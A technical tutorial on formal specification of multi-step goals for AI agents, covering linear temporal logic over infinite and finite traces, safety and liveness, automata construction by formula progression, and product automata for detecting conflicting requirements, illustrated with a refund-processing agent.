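# Formal specification of multi-step goals for AI agents: temporal logic, automata and checking requirements for conflict

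## Goals that unfold over time, and the logic for writing them

A multi-step goal is a condition on everything an agent does during a run, including the order of its actions. Examples are "never pay a refund before a supervisor has approved it" and "answer every customer who writes in". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language that expresses such conditions by adding a few operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually", to ordinary true-or-false logic. Each formula has an exact meaning and is either true or false of a given run, so a program can check the run against it. Programs can also turn formulas into automata, which are simple machines with finitely many states, and search these to find out whether several rules can all hold in the same run.

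The logic came out of the study of computer programs. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted a notion of correctness that would also fit programs that are not supposed to stop. For a program that computes an answer and halts, correctness relates the output to the input. An operating system has no final output to check. It should not halt, and it is correct if it responds to every request. Pnueli adapted two operators from tense logic, a branch of philosophical logic. F means "it will be that" and G means "henceforth always", so the requirement that every request is eventually granted can be written as G(request → F grant). The 1977 logic had no operator for "until", but later versions added one.

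In the late 1990s Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza brought the logic into AI planning, the study of how a machine can find a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. They used it to express goals about the whole course of a plan. But plans end, and Pnueli's formulas were about runs that go on forever. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, gave the name LTLf to the same formulas interpreted over finite runs. Others had already interpreted them this way, with little discussion of how it differs from the original, and the differences turned out to be larger than they look.

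### Why a target state is not enough

Classical planning states a goal as a condition on the state in which the plan ends, such as the parcel being at the depot. Suppose an agent handles refunds. After a customer requests a refund, a supervisor must approve it before the agent pays it and closes the case. The target state might be "the file contains an approval and a payment, and the case is closed". An agent that pays first and gets the approval afterwards reaches the same state, so the target does not capture the required order.

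A condition on the final state does not capture a standing prohibition either. If the agent emails a customer's card number to a stranger and then deletes the sent message, the final state may contain no trace of the disclosure. Repeated obligations are also awkward to express this way, since "pay after each request" applies to every request, and a help desk that never shuts has no final state.

The gap matters in practice for language-model agents that call tools such as search engines, file readers or payment systems. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code base. In one run, the agent searches, reads a file and answers from what it found. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory without searching. Both runs pass a test of the final answer, but only the first followed the procedure, and the second approach will fail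 silently once the code changes.

A temporally extended goal is a condition on the whole sequence of states or events in a run. Bauer and Haslum give examples for a bank of lifts in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*. Delivering every passenger is an ordinary goal. The rule that a passenger bound for a higher floor travels only upwards until delivery is a temporally extended goal, because it constrains how the passenger gets there.

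Target states can express more than this contrast suggests if the state also records some history. The final state of the refund run doesn't show the order of events only because the state, as described, keeps no record of the past. If we add the fact "a payment has gone out without approval", the rule simply requires that fact to be false in the final state. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) automates this method. It expresses goals in a variant of the logic that refers only to the present and the past, then translates them into ordinary planning problems that are only polynomially larger, so planners made for target states can solve them. The temporal formula determines which pieces of history to record, which is the hard part.

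### Propositions, labels and traces

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step of a run. The refund agent needs four:

- r: a customer requests a refund now
- a: the supervisor approves now
- p: the agent pays a refund now
- c: the agent closes the case now

All four propositions describe events. The proposition a is true at the step when the supervisor approves and false at the next step unless the supervisor approves again. Representing "approved" as a lasting fact would require another proposition.

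The labelling function determines which propositions are true at a step. It takes a state of the environment and returns the set of propositions true in that state. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) gives the standard form, L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of environment states, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP.

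When an agent calls tools, the label usually depends on both the call and its result. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) formalises rules for booking business travel, using one proposition for a call to the flight-booking tool and another for a call whose outcome confirms success. For the refund agent, we must likewise decide whether a payment that the bank rejects counts as a payment. A rule against early payments should probably cover the attempt, but a failed attempt hardly fulfils a duty to pay. To keep the example small, p stands here for a payment that goes through.

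Labels can also depend on stored data. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a supervising program computes each proposition from the current event and the state of the session, so it can handle propositions such as "this payment takes the day's total over the limit". Later steps use the labels without checking them, so any mistakes in the labels carry over.

A trace is the resulting sequence of sets, one per step. If a customer asks, the supervisor approves, and the agent pays and then closes the case, the trace is {r},{a},{p},{c}. A set may be empty, when nothing relevant happens, or contain several propositions. For example, {a,p} means that approval and payment happen in the same step.

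### The operators and their exact meaning

The grammar of LTL is short. A formula φ is one of the following, where q is any atomic proposition and ψ is another formula:

φ ::= q | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

The symbols ¬ and ∧ are "not" and "and"; X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The meaning comes from rules that fix when a formula is true at step i of an infinite trace σ = σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …

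- q is true at step i if q is a member of the set σᵢ.
- ¬φ is true at step i if φ is not.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at step i if φ and ψ both are.
- X φ is true at step i if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. "Or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and the remaining temporal operators are abbreviations. F φ, "eventually φ", is short for true U φ. G φ, "always φ", is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ holds at the current step and every later one. Weak until, φ W ψ, is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. Unlike φ U ψ, it can be true even if ψ never becomes true, provided φ holds forever.

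Two details of these rules are easy to miss and can change whether a formula is true. The present counts as part of the future, a choice Pnueli made explicitly, so F p is true at a step where the agent pays. And φ U ψ does not require φ to hold at the step where ψ first holds.

### Traces that end

LTLf keeps the grammar of LTL and changes only the rules that refer to later steps. In a finite trace with steps 0 to n, X φ is true at step i only if there is a next step (i < n) and φ is true there, and the step j in the rule for U must lie within the trace. F φ therefore means that φ is true at some step from the current one through the last, and G φ means that it is true at every step in that range.

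The formula G F φ shows how much the infinite-trace and finite-trace readings can differ. Let s be "the agent sends a status report". Over an infinite trace, G F s is true if every step is followed by another report, so the reports never stop. Over a finite trace, F s is true at the last step only if s is true there, since nothing comes later. A report at the last step also makes F s true at every earlier step. So on finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi observe, G F s means only that the last step is a report, which is not what anyone writing the formula intends. A run of a hundred steps with a single report at the end satisfies it, but a run with a report at every step except the last does not.

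Whether rules contradict each other can depend on whether traces are finite or infinite. Bauer and Haslum give the example G F q ∧ G F ¬q. An infinite trace that alternates between q and ¬q satisfies it, but no finite trace does, because q would have to be both true and false at the last step.

The next-step operator, X, causes smaller errors. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, found one in DECLARE, a widely used language for describing business processes by rules. Its rule for keeping two tasks from occurring next to each other is G(a ≡ X ¬b). On a finite trace, X ¬b is false at the last step regardless of b, so the formula also forbids a run from ending with task a, which no published description of the rule had mentioned. The fix is to write ¬X b instead of X ¬b. The two are equivalent on infinite traces but differ at the last step of a finite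 one.

One old way around this is to treat a finite run as an infinite one whose last state repeats for ever, as Bacchus and Kabanza did. This works well for propositions about lasting conditions, such as "the door is open", but badly for events, because a run that ends with a payment would become one in which the payment repeats for ever. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali instead pad the trace with an endless tail in which a special "end" proposition is true and all others are false. They found that every DECLARE rule except the faulty one about neighbouring tasks has the same result under ordinary LTL on the padded trace as under LTLf on the original.

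### Four requirements for the refund agent

| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | G(r → F p) | after every request, at once or later, comes a payment |
| Q2 | ¬p W a | no payment before the first approval |
| Q3 | G(c → G ¬p) | no payment at or after closure |
| Q4 | F c | the agent eventually closes the case |

Rules like these four are common. In the late 1990s, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications for *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, from at least 35 sources ranging from avionics to databases, and found that 92% were instances of a short list of patterns. Q1 is their "response" pattern, Q2 "precedence", Q4 "existence", and Q3 a case of "absence" that begins at a given event. Nearly three decades later, the travel rules in *MENTOR* follow three of these patterns: no booking until the agent has checked the distance (Q2),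 no flight once the distance turns out to be under 500 km (Q3), and a successful booking before the run ends (Q4). Rules of all four kinds also get the same verdict under both readings of a finite run, so the choice between LTL and LTLf matters little for the refund agent.

The trace {r},{a},{p},{c}, with steps numbered 0 to 3, satisfies Q1 to Q4. Evaluating Q1 starts with its inner formula F p, which is true at steps 0, 1 and 2, because the payment at step 2 is still ahead or happening, and false at step 3. The only request is at step 0, where F p is true, so r → F p is true there. It is also true at the other steps because r is false, so Q1 is true. Q2 is true because the first approval is at step 1 and the only step before it contains no payment. Q3 is true because the only closure is at step 3 and there is no payment at that step or later. Q4 is true because c occurs.

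Now swap two events: {r},{p},{a},{c}. The same four things happen and the run ends with the same event.

| | {r},{a},{p},{c} | {r},{p},{a},{c} |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | true | true |
| Q2 | true | **false** |
| Q3 | true | true |
| Q4 | true | true |

Q2 fails because the payment at step 1 comes before the approval at step 2. Weak until would also be satisfied if no payment ever occurred, but here a payment does occur.

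The formulas permit more than their English glosses suggest. Q2 allows approval and payment at the same step, because ¬p need not hold when a arrives. For example, a trace that opens with {r},{a,p} satisfies Q2. The version of precedence that Dwyer and colleagues use excludes this, and would be written here as ¬p W (a ∧ ¬p). They also warn that neither response nor precedence matches events one to one. Two requests followed by a single payment satisfy Q1, and after the first approval Q2 permits any number of payments, including ones that no supervisor has seen.

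For a real agent with many customers, that would be a serious flaw. The usual remedy is to give each customer or case its own propositions. Anand and colleagues track each pair of cities separately, so that a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto to Montreal, and a short distance on one route does not block flights on all the others. For the refund agent, the simplest approach is to use a separate trace for each case.

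LTL cannot express every rule directly. It has no numbers and no clock, so conditions such as "refunds over 500 euros" or "within ten days" must come in through the labelling function. It also cannot express some kinds of counting. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that no LTLf formula picks out exactly the traces with an even number of steps. Finally, no LTL formula can express "the supervisor is always able to cancel", because a formula describes what happens in a run rather than what could happen. Two systems may produce the same traces even if only one has a cancel button, as long as nobody presses it.

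### Safety and liveness

Q2 and Q3 prohibit something, while Q1 and Q4 demand something. Leslie Lamport named this distinction safety and liveness in 1977. A safety property rules out some bad event, and a liveness property requires some good event eventually. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a property as a set of infinite traces, which for a formula is its language, the set of all traces that satisfy it. They then ask whether a prefix, a finite beginning of a trace, can settle if the property holds.

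A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, so the violation happens at an identifiable step. Any run that begins {r},{p} violates Q2, and any run that begins {r},{a},{c},{p} violates Q3, regardless of what follows.

A property is a liveness property if every prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. After {r} and then a thousand empty steps, Q1 remains open because the agent may still pay. Q4 stays open until the agent closes the case. No prefix violates either property, however long the delay.

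Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Q2 written with the strong until, ¬p U a, combines a safety property, that no payment is made before the first approval, with a liveness property, that an approval eventually comes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The choice between W and U therefore affects who is blamed. With U, the agent violates its specification if the supervisor never approves anything, which the agent may have no power to change.

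The distinction also determines whether a violation can be prevented while the agent is running. A program that watches the agent can stop it just before the payment that would break Q2 or Q3, but there is no such moment for Q1 and Q4. Elkoussy and Perez's checker therefore blocks tool calls that would definitely violate a rule, but waits until the run has ended to check rules of the form "this must eventually happen". Those rules can be decided then because a finished run either contains c or does not. De Giacomo and Vardi consider the word "liveness" not quite right for finite traces because an unmet duty does become visible, though only at the end.

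Prohibitions alone make a poor specification, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them. Anand and colleagues note that their rules about distance checks and short flights would allow an agent to check the distance and then stop, so they add a duty to book. Some of the agents they tested never booked anything. A refund agent that did nothing while a customer waited would satisfy Q2 and Q3 on every run and break Q1 and Q4.

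## From a formula to an automaton

To evaluate Q1 at the step of a request, a checker that follows the truth rules of LTL has to search the rest of the trace for a payment. An automaton instead reads the trace once, from the first step to the last. It has finitely many states and stores only the current one, which it updates at each step. That state must therefore summarise everything about the past that still matters to the goal. For Q1, even after ten thousand steps, it only needs to record whether a customer is still waiting for a payment.

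A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has four parts:

- a finite set of states
- one start state
- a transition function δ, which takes the current state and the set of propositions true at the current step, and returns the next state
- a set of accepting states

The automaton reads a finite trace by beginning in the start state and applying δ once per step. It accepts the trace if it is in an accepting state after the last step. In a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), the same state and set of propositions may allow several next states, or none. One trace can then have many runs, and the NFA accepts the trace if at least one of them ends in an accepting state.

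### Formula progression

Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. One way to find its states is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into a remainder: a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The method first moves negations inward until they stand only in front of atomic propositions, so Q1 becomes G(¬r ∨ F p). Let prog(φ, σ) be the remainder of φ after a step at which exactly the propositions in σ are true. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, call this the "after" function. Its main rules are:

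- prog(q, σ) is true if q is in σ and false otherwise; for ¬q it is the other way round.
- prog(φ ∧ ψ, σ) = prog(φ, σ) ∧ prog(ψ, σ), and likewise for ∨.
- prog(X φ, σ) = φ
- prog(F φ, σ) = prog(φ, σ) ∨ F φ
- prog(G φ, σ) = prog(φ, σ) ∧ G φ
- prog(φ U ψ, σ) = prog(ψ, σ) ∨ (prog(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ)), and likewise for W.

Each rule separates the part of the formula that the current step decides from the part that depends on later steps. If a trace starts with σ and has at least one more step, it satisfies φ exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies prog(φ, σ). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this for finite traces in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*, by induction on the structure of the formula.

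The last step needs separate treatment because nothing follows it. Xiao and colleagues check whether that step, taken as a trace of length one, satisfies the current remainder. This makes acceptance a property of transitions rather than states. A simpler method works for formulas without X. When the trace ends, it counts every outstanding F or U formula as false and every outstanding G or W formula as true. A remainder is an accepting state if it then evaluates to true. This method fails for X because X G ¬p is false at the last step, yet its remainder, G ¬p, would count as true.

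### The automata for Q1 and Q2

If the formula is Q1 and the next step contains a request but no payment, ¬r becomes false and F p becomes false ∨ F p, which is just F p. The remainder is F p ∧ Q1, meaning that a payment is due and the rule still applies to later requests. If the step instead contains a payment, or no request, the remainder is Q1.

From F p ∧ Q1, a payment leads back to Q1, and a step without a payment leaves the formula unchanged. A second request adds another copy of F p, but F p ∧ F p is equivalent to F p. No other remainders arise, so the automaton has two states.

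| State of the Q1 automaton | Remainder | Payment | Request, no payment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing owed (start, accepting) | Q1 | nothing owed | payment owed | nothing owed |
| payment owed (not accepting) | F p ∧ Q1 | nothing owed | payment owed | payment owed |

For Q2 (¬p W a), an approval turns the formula into true, and a payment without an approval turns it into false. No later step can change either result. Any other step leaves the formula unchanged.

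| State of the Q2 automaton | Remainder | Approval | Payment, no approval | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start, accepting) | ¬p W a | approved | broken | waiting |
| approved (accepting) | true | approved | approved | approved |
| broken (not accepting) | false | broken | broken | broken |

On the correct run {r},{a},{p},{c}, the Q2 automaton stays in "waiting" after the request, then moves to "approved" and stays there. On {r},{p},{a},{c}, it enters "broken" at the second step and cannot leave that state, even though approval comes at the third. The Q1 automaton ends in "nothing owed" on both runs.

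The tables show how safety differs from liveness. No transition leaves "broken", but a payment always leads out of "payment owed". Choosing between weak and strong until changes only which states are accepting. The automaton for ¬p U a has the same states and transitions as the one for Q2, but "waiting" is not an accepting state.

### Why progression stops

Xiao and colleagues show that progression can produce only finitely many logically different formulas. Each rule only recombines, by "and" and "or", pieces that the original formula already contains: its atomic propositions, negated or not, and its subformulas that begin with a temporal operator. With n such pieces there are at most 2^(2^n) logically different combinations. Q1 has four pieces (Q1 itself, ¬r, F p and p), so the bound is 65,536 states, of which the automaton uses two.

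The number of states depends on recognising when two remainders are the same. Deciding full equivalence of temporal formulas takes a lot of computation, so *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) uses a stricter test that is common in this kind of work. The test treats each temporal subformula as an opaque variable and checks whether the two formulas are equivalent in ordinary propositional logic. It matches F p ∧ F p with F p, but misses that (¬p U a) ∧ F a is equivalent to ¬p U a, even though ¬p U a implies F a. A missed equivalence adds an extra state but never makes the automaton wrong, and a later minimisation step can merge the duplicates.

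Progression also creates only the states that some trace can reach. *Automata and LTL Model Checking* (Könighofer, 2023) describes the textbook translation for infinite traces, which instead creates a state for every consistent assignment of true or false to the subformulas. For ¬h U c, which has the same form as the strong version of Q2, the textbook translation produces eight states plus a start state, while progression produces three.

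A program can stop before it has built the whole automaton. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends a tool that computes a state's transitions only when the search reaches that state. Synthesis is the automatic construction of a strategy from a formula. Lidell and Piterman report that a tool using formulas as states won the LTLf track of the latest synthesis competition. The same rewriting can also be done one step at a time while an agent is running.

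### Infinite traces and Büchi automata

A help desk that never closes has no last step, so acceptance can't depend on a final state. A Büchi automaton has the same parts as a finite automaton but accepts an infinite trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The tables for Q1 and Q2 work unchanged under this condition. If the agent eventually pays after every request, the Q1 automaton visits "nothing owed" infinitely often. If one request never leads to a payment, the automaton stays in "payment owed" forever.

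Over finite traces, every NFA has an equivalent DFA, but some nondeterministic Büchi automata, which read infinite traces, have no deterministic equivalent. *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences* (Geatti and Montanari, 2023) gives the standard example, the set of traces in which some event happens only finitely often. If p means that the agent makes a payment, the formula for this set is F G ¬p, which holds when, from some point on, the agent never pays.

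Two states suffice if the automaton may be nondeterministic. It starts in "watching", where it can read anything and either stay or move to "quiet" at any step. "Quiet" is accepting, but the automaton can remain there only while no payment occurs. If payments eventually stop, a run that moves to "quiet" after the last one stays there forever, and one such run is enough for the automaton to accept. If payments never stop, no run can stay in "quiet" forever, so the automaton rejects.

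No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces with finitely many payments. If one did, it would accept the trace with no payments, so it would reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. If one payment came next, followed only by steps without payments, the trace would still contain finitely many payments, so the automaton would reach an accepting state again. Adding another payment after each such visit, forever, produces a trace with infinitely many payments. Because the automaton is deterministic, this trace has a single run, which visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton would therefore accept the trace, which contradicts the assumption.

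Progression can't resolve this by itself. Whatever the agent has done so far, the remainder of F G ¬p is equivalent to F G ¬p, because no finite beginning brings the goal closer or makes it impossible.

Deterministic automata can express every LTL formula if they have a richer acceptance condition. A Rabin automaton, for example, has a list of pairs of state sets. It accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often. The classical method first builds a nondeterministic Büchi automaton and then makes it deterministic. Esparza and colleagues describe this method as hard to implement efficiently and often inefficient in practice. This difficulty disappears over finite traces, which is one reason De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, expected LTLf to lead to practical tools.

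### Limit-deterministic automata

Nondeterminism is a problem when an agent acts in an uncertain world. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to one of several next states with fixed probabilities. To find the strategy most likely to satisfy a formula, a planner runs an automaton for the formula alongside the MDP. If the automaton is nondeterministic, something has to choose among its transitions, and the right choice may depend on random events that have not happened yet. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither the agent nor the environment has the foresight to make that choice.

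A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton restricts nondeterministic choices by dividing its states into two parts. One part contains all the accepting states, and every transition in it is deterministic. A run can enter this part but never leave it, so an accepting run makes only finitely many nondeterministic choices. The automaton for F G ¬p has this form once we add a rejecting state for payments that occur after the run enters the deterministic part.

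The agent can make the jump itself, as an extra action that in effect commits it to no more payments. It can also wait until jumping is safe. Under a fixed finite-memory strategy, a run of a finite MDP will, with probability 1, enter a group of states it never leaves. If no payment occurs in that group, the agent can jump without risk.

Weinhuber and colleagues call an automaton "good-for-MDP" if an agent that makes the automaton's nondeterministic choices itself can still reach the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula in every finite MDP. Not every limit-deterministic automaton has this property. In *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, Sickert, Esparza and colleagues build limit-deterministic automata directly from formulas. The nondeterministic part guesses which subformulas of the form G φ will eventually hold, and the deterministic part verifies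 the guess. Sickert and colleagues report that these automata can be significantly smaller than Rabin automata.

### How large the automata become

| Automaton | Logic | States in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| NFA | LTLf | exponential in the formula |
| DFA | LTLf | doubly exponential |
| nondeterministic Büchi | LTL | exponential |
| limit-deterministic Büchi, deterministic Rabin | LTL | doubly exponential |

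For finite traces, the two exponentials come from the two stages of the translation. De Giacomo and Vardi first translate the formula into an NFA, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. They then turn the NFA into a DFA by the subset construction. Each DFA state is the set of NFA states that the trace so far could have reached, so an NFA with m states can produce a DFA with up to 2^m states.

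Some rules need this much memory. Suppose each case has a number of n binary digits, and the number read out at the end of a run must match one that came up earlier. A fairly short formula can express the rule by comparing digits one at a time. Any number could come last, so the state of a DFA must record the whole set of numbers seen so far. With five digits, there are 32 possible numbers and more than four billion sets of them. An NFA needs far fewer states, because each of its runs can track one earlier number and only one has to accept. For infinite traces, *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) gives a family of LTL formulas whose size grows linearly with n while every equivalent deterministic automaton has at least 2^(2^n) states.

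The automata for requirements like Q1 to Q4 stay small because they need to record very little about the past. Each part of a requirement is still pending, settled or violated, and the automata don't need to count repeated events. Progression gives three states for Q3 (open, closed and broken) and two for Q4.

Measurements also suggest that the worst case is rare. *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) compared minimised DFAs with NFAs for three families of benchmark formulas. The two had equal numbers of states in one family, and the NFA was slightly larger in the other two, although in theory the DFA can be exponentially larger. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used 1,145 formulas from the synthesis competition, each a conjunction of several requirements. With a limit of 300 seconds, only 30 ran out of time while the tool was building the DFAs for individual requirements. This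 is good evidence about single requirements but weaker evidence about a long rulebook, because combining many small automata can still produce a large one.

The way a rule is written also affects the size of the automaton. If the rule uses only operators that refer to the past, such as "has happened before", a DFA can update the truth value of every subformula from the values at the previous step. Its state holds one truth value per subformula, so the number of states is at most singly exponential in the length of the formula. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) shows that such formulas have the same expressive power as LTLf. Translating between the two forms takes a lot of computation, so only someone who writes the rule about the past from the start gets the benefit.

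Tools for finite traces can also help with infinite ones. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates LTL into LTLf+, a logic that places LTLf conditions on the finite prefixes of an infinite trace. The worst case remains doubly exponential, but a tool can minimise every intermediate DFA, which can speed up synthesis considerably.

### What LTLf cannot express, and LDLf

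Some simple automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, no LTLf formula expresses the rule that the agent must send a status report, s, at every even-numbered step (0, 2, 4 and so on) and may either send or omit it at odd-numbered ones. A DFA for this rule needs three states: "even", "odd" and "broken". From "even", a report leads to "odd" and a missing report leads to "broken". From "odd", every step leads back to "even".

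An obvious attempt at a formula is s ∧ G(s → ¬X X ¬s), which requires a report at step 0 and, two steps after any report, another report unless the trace has ended. This is too strict. An agent that reports at steps 0, 1, 2 and 4 of a five-step run follows the rule but violates the formula, because the optional report at step 1 makes a report at step 3 mandatory.

No LTLf formula can express the even-step rule. De Giacomo and Vardi recall that LTLf has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over finite traces, in which one can quantify over steps and compare their order. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) uses this fact to translate formulas into first-order logic and pass them to MONA, an existing program that produces DFAs. Geatti and Montanari explain that LTLf corresponds to counter-free DFAs, in which repeating the same block of steps can never make the automaton cycle through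 several different states. The automaton for the even-step rule does cycle this way, since a series of reports switches it between "even" and "odd". For the same reason, no LTLf formula can express "an auditor reviews every second payment".

DFAs accept exactly the regular languages, the sets of traces that regular expressions can describe. Regular expressions would therefore cover the missing rules, but they have no direct way to write "not" or "and". Adding these makes it extraordinarily expensive to check whether any trace fits the expression: the cost exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. De Giacomo and Vardi instead put regular expressions inside the temporal operators. The result is linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf). Its formulas φ and path expressions ρ have this grammar, where θ is any formula without temporal operators:

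φ ::= q | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨ρ⟩φ

ρ ::= θ | φ? | ρ + ρ | ρ ; ρ | ρ*

A path expression describes a stretch of the trace. The expression θ matches a single step at which θ is true. The test φ? matches an empty stretch at a point where φ is true. The symbol + means a choice, the semicolon means one stretch followed by another, and the star means zero or more repetitions. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at step i if φ is true at some step j of the trace and ρ matches the stretch from i up to, but not including, j. The formula [ρ]φ, short for ¬⟨ρ⟩¬φ, requires φ at every step j of the trace for which ρ matches that stretch.

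The LTLf operators are special cases. X φ is ⟨true⟩φ, F φ is ⟨true*⟩φ, G φ is [true*]φ, and φ U ψ is ⟨(φ? ; true)*⟩ψ. Q1 becomes [true*](r → ⟨true*⟩p). The rule about even-numbered steps is now short:

[(true ; true)*] s

LDLf can express every regular language, which LTLf cannot, but its worst-case complexity is about the same. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both logics, so it needs at most polynomial memory in the length of the formula. Translating a formula to a DFA is doubly exponential in the worst case for both.

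An automaton with finitely many states cannot keep a count that has no upper limit, so it cannot check rules that need one. For example, if every request must have its own payment and any number of requests can be open at once, a checker has to count the unpaid requests.

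## Intersection: can all the requirements be met at once?

A trace satisfies both requirements if the automata for Q1 and Q2 both accept it. The set of all such traces is the intersection of the two languages, and if that set is empty, the requirements contradict each other. To check whether it is empty, a program combines the two automata into their product, a single automaton that runs both on the same trace, and searches it for a path to an accepting state.

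### The product of two automata

Suppose two DFAs have transition functions δ₁ and δ₂. Their product is a DFA with these parts:

- The states are all pairs (s₁, s₂) of a state of one automaton and a state of the other.
- The start state is the pair of start states.
- Both automata move at every step: δ((s₁, s₂), σ) = (δ₁(s₁, σ), δ₂(s₂, σ)), where σ is the set of propositions true at that step.
- A pair is accepting if s₁ and s₂ are both accepting.

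After any number of steps, the pair holds the states that the two automata would reach separately, so the product accepts exactly the traces that both accept. To add a third requirement, we take the product again, and the states become triples.

The automaton for Q1 has two states and the one for Q2 has three, so the product has six. Two of these include "broken", a state that no trace can leave, and the table merges them into one row. The table covers steps with one event and steps with all three.

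| State of the product | Request | Approval | Payment | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing owed, waiting (start, accepting) | owed, waiting | nothing owed, approved | broken | nothing owed, approved |
| owed, waiting | owed, waiting | owed, approved | broken | nothing owed, approved |
| nothing owed, approved (accepting) | owed, approved | nothing owed, approved | nothing owed, approved | nothing owed, approved |
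| owed, approved | owed, approved | owed, approved | nothing owed, approved | nothing owed, approved |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

A program can check whether the product accepts anything by treating it as a graph and searching for a path of at least one step from the start state to an accepting state. A breadth-first search checks shorter paths before longer ones, so if the product accepts anything, the search also finds a shortest accepted sequence.

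The shortest witness for Q1 and Q2 is a single empty step, which is not very informative. It is more useful to check whether the agent can satisfy both rules when a customer asks for a refund. The shortest witness containing a request is the one-step trace {r,a,p}, in which request, approval and payment coincide. If each step can contain only one event, the two shortest witnesses have three steps each. The first, {r},{a},{p}, follows the expected order. In the second, {a},{r},{p}, the supervisor approves a refund before anyone has requested it. Q2 allows this, which whoever wrote the rule may not have noticed.

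The product can also expose dead ends that no single automaton shows. Combining Q1 to Q4 gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 states, of which traces can reach 16. The agent can still satisfy all four requirements from only six of those. The trace {r},{c}, in which the agent closes the case while it still owes a payment, leads to a dead end. A later payment would satisfy Q1, and Q3 holds as long as no payment follows, so each requirement can still be satisfied on its own. They can't all be satisfied together, because Q1 now requires a payment and Q3 forbids it. Programs usually delete such states. *Simplifying LTL Model Checking Given Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls this trimming, which keeps only the states and transitions that appear in at least one accepting run and takes time proportional to the size of the automaton.

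### A payment freeze

Suppose the company now suspends all payments, which adds the requirement G ¬p, and a customer asks for a refund at some point, which adds F r. The second formula is an assumption about customers rather than an instruction to the agent, but the check treats it like any other requirement.

Each of the two new formulas has a two-state automaton. The freeze automaton moves from "intact" to "lifted" at the first payment and accepts only in "intact". The F r automaton moves from "no request yet" to "requested" at the first request and accepts only in "requested". If we leave out Q2 for now, the product of Q1, the freeze and F r has eight states, and traces can reach five of them.

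| Reachable state | A trace that leads there | What fails if the trace ends there |
|---|---|---|
| nothing owed, intact, no request yet | one empty step | F r |
| owed, intact, requested | {r} | Q1 |
| nothing owed, lifted, no request yet | {p} | the freeze and F r |
| nothing owed, lifted, requested | {r},{p} | the freeze |
| owed, lifted, requested | {p},{r} | Q1 and the freeze |

The only accepting state would be "nothing owed, intact, requested", and no trace reaches it. A request without a payment leads to "owed", only a payment leaves "owed", and a payment lifts the freeze. The three requirements therefore contradict each other. Adding Q2 can't resolve the conflict, because another requirement can only remove traces.

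The contradiction also follows directly from the formulas. F r requires a request at some step i, Q1 then requires a payment at step i or later, and the freeze forbids payment at every step. This argument doesn't assume that the trace ends, so it also holds for infinite traces. F r is necessary for the contradiction, because without a request the agent can satisfy both Q1 and the freeze by doing nothing, although Q1 then holds only because nothing triggers it.

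### What the checker returns

If the requirements are compatible, the checker returns a witness, an example run that meets them all; otherwise it returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the requirements that cannot all be met together. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses small language models to translate ordinary language into LTL. It gets both kinds of answer from the BLACK solver and can use them to improve the translation.

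A contradictory set of requirements is a core of itself, so a core is useful only if it leaves out irrelevant requirements. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) defines a minimal core as one that becomes satisfiable if we drop any one requirement, and a minimum core as a minimal core with the fewest requirements.

A simple way to find a minimal core is to leave out one requirement at a time and check the rest. If the rest is still contradictory, the requirement stays out. Otherwise it goes back in.

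| Left out | Are the other three compatible? | A witness |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | yes | {r} |
| Q2 | no | none |
| freeze | yes | {r},{a},{p} |
| F r | yes | one empty step |

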